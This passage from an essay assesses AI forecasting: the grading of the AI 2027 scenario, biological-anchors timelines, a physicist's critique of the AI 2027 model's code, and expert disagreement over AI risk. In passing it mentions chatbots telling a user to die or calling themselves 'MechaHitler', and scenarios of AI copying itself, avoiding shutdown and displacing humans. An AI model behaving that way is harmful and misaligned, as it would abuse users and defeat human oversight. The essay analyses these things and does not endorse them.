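His method was similar to the homework forecasters do for a survey question. He took published work on how quickly companies were enlarging their models and extrapolated the trend. Then he asked what people would obviously try next with a system that predicts text well. He told Collier that he had been "kind of lucky" to get the exact years right.

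Some of his misses came from homework he hadn't done. He expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, since researchers already knew how to train AI to play. He now says he should have done rough sums on the business side, because processing a game's images is very expensive and the feature would have brought OpenAI little extra revenue. He also expected new chip factories to end the shortage of AI chips by 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political camps. Neither happened, though he is unsure how much propaganda goes undetected.

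### How AI 2027 did in its first year

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, a more detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within three years. They graded its predictions for 2025 themselves. For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion in June. It got there in October, taking six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

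Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. They averaged the results within categories such as revenue and computing power, then averaged the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and the group didn't want those to dominate. Averaging by category is reasonable, but they chose it while grading their own work. One of the graders later told readers of the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

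Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others were too low. The best SWE-bench Verified score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

One of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research, largely because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 before METR published its trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the project said this was why it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. By the end of 2025, it thought the speedup was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

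The written parts of the scenario are harder to grade. The scenario predicted that AI products would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, and the group couldn't decide how far that exclusion applied to Grok.

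We also can't tell from a pace of 65% whether the work behind AI 2027 made it more accurate than a quicker forecast would have been. That would require grading other people's forecasts on the same measures. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey made the same mistake about SWE-bench and a larger one about revenue. This counts slightly in the scenario's favour, although the scenario was written a few months later, when newer figures were available.

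### Choosing forecasters after they have been right

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay became famous because much of it came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens by claiming that he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. That opening exaggerates how much his record proves.

Suppose 200 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. The chance that any one of them gets at least nine right is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

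1 − (1 − 11/1024)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88.

So someone will probably have a brilliant record even though nobody has any skill. If journalists look for whoever did best, they will find that person, who should expect to get five of the next ten right.

Luck alone doesn't explain Kokotajlo's accuracy. The reader who graded his essay rated many of the correct predictions as speculative when he made them, and few people wrote anything so detailed in 2021, so there were fewer chances for someone to succeed by luck. But nobody knows how many similar forecasts readers have forgotten. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a less famous blogger checked his own year-by-year predictions and gave the first one a D. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%. If these forecasts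 had come true, the people who made them might be as well known as Kokotajlo.

The same bias affects the choice of whole groups. Collier mentions a remark that the "crazy bullish futurists" have been more accurate about AI than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo largely agrees, but he adds that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several other people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected artificial general intelligence by now. He considers them a small minority compared with those who dismissed the idea for years. He may be right, but testing the comparison would require a list of bold and moderate forecasts made before anyone knew the results.

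State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is closer to such a list. The annual report publishes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That makes 48% fully right. The figure for Kokotajlo's essay is 54%, but the two sets of predictions differ too much in difficulty for a fair comparison.

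The report publishes a grade for every prediction, but it doesn't always grade strictly. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It counted this as right based on a Google model that came within about 1.4 percentage points of that accuracy with roughly a fifth of the parameters.

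The forecasts Kokotajlo made after people had begun to notice him are a fairer basis for judging him. He finished in the top tenth of the AI Digest survey, and AI 2027 described faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. That record is good but less astonishing than the 2021 essay, as one would expect if the essay's success came partly from skill and partly from luck. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again in January 2026, with new questions. Seeing where the leaders of the first survey finish in the second would help show whether they were skilled or lucky.

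## Does more work improve forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive?

To predict next year's score on a benchmark, a forecaster can look up this year's score and how fast scores have been rising. Human-level AI has no such scale, so the forecaster must choose something to measure, decide what value would amount to human-level ability, and pick a curve that leads there from today's value, and it may take decades to find out whether those choices were good.

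Forecasters don't agree on how to define human-level AI. In spring 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the superforecasters gave 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same results instead describes AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a stricter definition.

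The dates also come with a condition. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80% in both groups. They then gave a year on the assumption that this would happen. For the median expert, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, which makes 60% overall, so AGI becomes more likely than not at some point between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

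### Biological anchors

In the early 2020s, the best-known attempt to calculate a date was a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains in a summary, she treated computing power as a key bottleneck, which let her work with a quantity that people can measure. The calculation has five steps:

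1. Estimate how many operations (single pieces of arithmetic on a computer) it would have taken to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that number each year to allow for better methods.
3. Estimate how many operations a dollar will buy each year.
4. Estimate the most that anyone will spend on training one model.
5. Find the probability that this money will buy enough operations.

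The first step uses biology. A human brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ operations over 32 years (about a billion seconds). This is one estimate of the computation needed to turn a newborn into a capable adult. Another anchor is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which is about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times as much.

Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, for training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain:

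operations needed = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

The middle term is the horizon length, or how long the system must work before it gets feedback on its performance. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run research projects might have to work for months first. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, and the choice greatly affects the forecast date. A horizon 1,000 times longer requires 1,000 times the computation, or about ten more doublings. If the computation that a project can afford doubles every 18 months, after allowing for better methods, the longer horizon delays transformative AI by 15 years.

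Cotra could not have determined by experiment how much weight each anchor deserved. She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and assigned the other 10% to the possibility that all of them were too low.

A long report can therefore improve many inputs without making the date much more certain. Suppose the horizon length is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 in either direction and the price of computation by a factor of 10. In powers of ten, the errors are 3 and 1, and if they are independent they combine as

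√(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16.

If months of research on chip prices halved the smaller error, the total error would fall only from about 3.16 to √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04. Halving the larger error, which comes from uncertainty about horizon length, would reduce the total to 1.80, but nobody knew how to do that.

The report's median was about 2050, and in August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. By then she had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research, and thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with foreseeing the current boom, but argues that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible because most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That argument relies on other forecasts, and LEAP's experts, using their own definition, still say 2050.

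Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, made a more modest claim for the report. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. Such limits are easier to defend than a median. If enough computing power for even a very demanding anchor becomes available this century, a forecaster who expects human-level AI to take 500 years needs to explain why. But the limits hold only if computing power is the main obstacle.

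### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a timeline model alongside its AI 2027 scenario. The main forecasters were Eli Lifland, who had also entered the Hypermind contest, and Nikola Jurkovic. They chose a narrower target than AGI, which they called the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

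The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon for software tasks. It starts from 15 minutes at 80% reliability and assumes that the horizon initially doubles in about 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years.

They also had to choose a curve, and each gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady doubling and about the same to an accelerating curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long each combination takes, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

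| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then shortens these times, on the assumption that better AI speeds up AI research. A computer repeats the calculation many times, drawing inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges, to produce a spread of dates.

The second method, which the forecasters preferred, has more stages. It first estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems. It then extends the time horizon to about half a month and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as handling more complex software.

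### What a physicist found in the code

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's 300 or so lines of code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The forecasters gave little reason for choosing 10% and did not include any uncertainty in that figure.

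METR's 11 data points were too few to determine which curve to use. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves, and both matched the data closely. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six defensible curves without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, from the recent pace | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
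| AI 2027's accelerating curve, Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The two steepest curves now look wrong. METR's highest figure at 80% reliability in May 2026 was about three hours, far below 1.5 months, which is about 250 working hours.

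The method with more stages relied even more on judgement. Its write-up describes fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use the fitted date. It used ranges that the forecasters each entered by hand, and Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" these estimates. The fit depended on a guess that scores would level off at 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. titotal didn't believe that result either, and by the end of 2025 the best score had roughly doubled. The gaps at the end also weren't based on data, and they added about 24 months to the 18 or so in the time-horizon stage.

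Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they say that fixing a bug in how the model estimated AI's contribution to research would have delayed the median by nine months. titotal had noticed that, when run backwards, the model implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself estimated the effect of AI tools at 3% to 30%. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the team's own, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs.

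They still defend the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at everything could do any task a person can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. They also think that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. titotal doubts this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

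Part of the dispute is about what "horizon" means. An infinite horizon makes sense if the term refers to the time a person would need for a task, but not if it refers to the task's difficulty, because there will always be a harder task. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it doesn't follow from the argument that this will happen in four years.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal advises making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and worries that people have based life decisions on a "shoddy toy model". Lifland replies that some decisions depend on an assumed date for AI's arrival, even if no one states it. Someone who starts law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI won't make the degree worthless before it pays off. He thinks combining a flawed model with judgement is better than using judgement alone.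 That is plausible, but the model's record can't yet confirm it.

### When the dates keep moving

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts over the years for when AGI will arrive. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The oldest figures are rough, and the last row is calculated by subtracting 1.5 years, which is how far they said their forecasts had moved.

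| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The project now also forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

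In the geopolitical tournament, people who frequently revised their forecasts tended to be more accurate, so frequent revision is not in itself a bad sign. But those forecasters were mostly responding to news. A timeline can also change because someone has fixed the model or changed their mind about an input, and such a revision is more informative about the method than about AI.

Corrections to the AI 2027 model cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, although nothing had happened in the world to justify the change. By the p(1 − p) test for overreaction, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 55% should total 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25 on average over its whole life. The corrections alone account for 0.25² ≈ 0.06, a quarter of that. Lifland suspected that the model contained mistakes and had partly allowed for them, so his own median for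 a superhuman coder was already 2030, later than either method gave.

Only part of the April 2026 revision was a response to evidence. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept up the fast pace of recent years and METR had improved its measurements. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement required this change. At four months per doubling, the shorter horizon brings the date forward by about six months.

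Lifland started in 2021 from the view that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates. He later moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, and he attributes part of that change to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. He may have learned from their arguments or simply absorbed their opinion.

Several checks can distinguish good updating from an unstable method. The project could run an old version of its model on new data, changing nothing else, to see how much of a revision comes from events. Outsiders can check whether revisions are predictable. If a forecaster's probabilities keep moving in the same direction, she is probably responding too slowly, because she should already have allowed for changes she could predict. Median dates are a less exact guide, since they naturally drift later as time passes without AGI. The range of likely dates should also narrow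 over time. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expects this on average, but that uncertainty could grow if AGI came to look further off.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried another check by adding two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and took 20 as the value for an automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

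log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The exact requirement matters much less here than it did with time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three or four months. The starting value matters more. An uplift of 1.2, the upper end of a range that METR had measured but thought too low, would add about a year.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs. The project admits that its forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling on his own inputs.

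The August update shortened timelines slightly and was still the latest one on the AI Futures Project's blog in late November. It also made the dates conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the forecast if governments or companies slow AI down.

### Many hours, little agreement

Careful work mostly hasn't brought forecasters closer to agreement, though enough of it should if it leads people towards the truth. In the 2022 tournament, four months of debate with prizes on offer changed few minds about the long-run risks.

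The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a narrower subject, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would change each other's minds.

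| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned experts' estimates changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

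Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also had similar timelines for AI capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned experts gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

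The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned experts with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both are base rates of a kind, and eighty hours of reading won't show which one applies to something that has never happened before. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a gap of nearly 23.

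People who study AI timelines professionally disagree too. In 2025, when Lifland's median for AGI was in the early 2030s, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that AGI was more likely decades away. He doubts that automating AI research would cause the rapid acceleration that AI 2027 depends on.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are a partial exception. Their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and are now about four years apart. But they work together on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

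### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so near-term accuracy gave little basis for choosing between experts who disagreed about the distant future.

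The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest, so these data do not support claims that good forecasters have shown AI risk to be either small or large.

The result doesn't show that skill at short-run forecasting is useless over longer periods. The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about long-run risk, since nobody can yet measure the accuracy of forecasts about 2100. If the true risk lies between the two camps' estimates, better forecasters might cluster in the middle. The correlation would still be zero, because it only measures whether better forecasters tend toward one camp.

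The test was also weak. Most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI, and nearly all the participants were good forecasters, which makes any correlation harder to find. A record on AI questions alone might be more informative, but there were few of those and their outcomes were closely related. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

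### What the work is good for

Extra effort has helped more to expose mistakes in forecasts than to settle when human-level AI will arrive. The AI 2027 forecasters published their code, which allowed titotal to show that their curve becomes infinite. A researcher who answers "2047" after a minute's thought may be relying on an equally strange assumption, but nobody can find it.

Breaking a forecast into parts also makes contradictions visible. titotal noticed that one of the gaps in the AI 2027 model assumed a doubling time of 3 months at a stage when the accelerating curve would already have reduced it to 1.2 months. The 69-year difference between researchers' dates for automating all tasks and all occupations was visible only because the survey included both questions. A forecaster who had worked through both would probably have noticed the contradiction.

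A model also produces predictions that people can check before the final date. The next table extends the time horizon from 15 minutes in April 2025 under four assumptions, excluding any speedup from AI doing research.

| Assumption | May 2026 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 0.9 hours | 9 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours | 64 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 2.4 hours | 9,900 hours |
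| Doubling every 3.5 months | 3.3 hours | 310 hours |

METR's figure for May 2026 was 3.1 hours. METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but doubling every seven months now looks much too slow. The result can't show whether growth is steady or accelerating, the main point in dispute. Steady and accelerating growth would give enormously different figures by April 2028, but that is only a few months before Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder.
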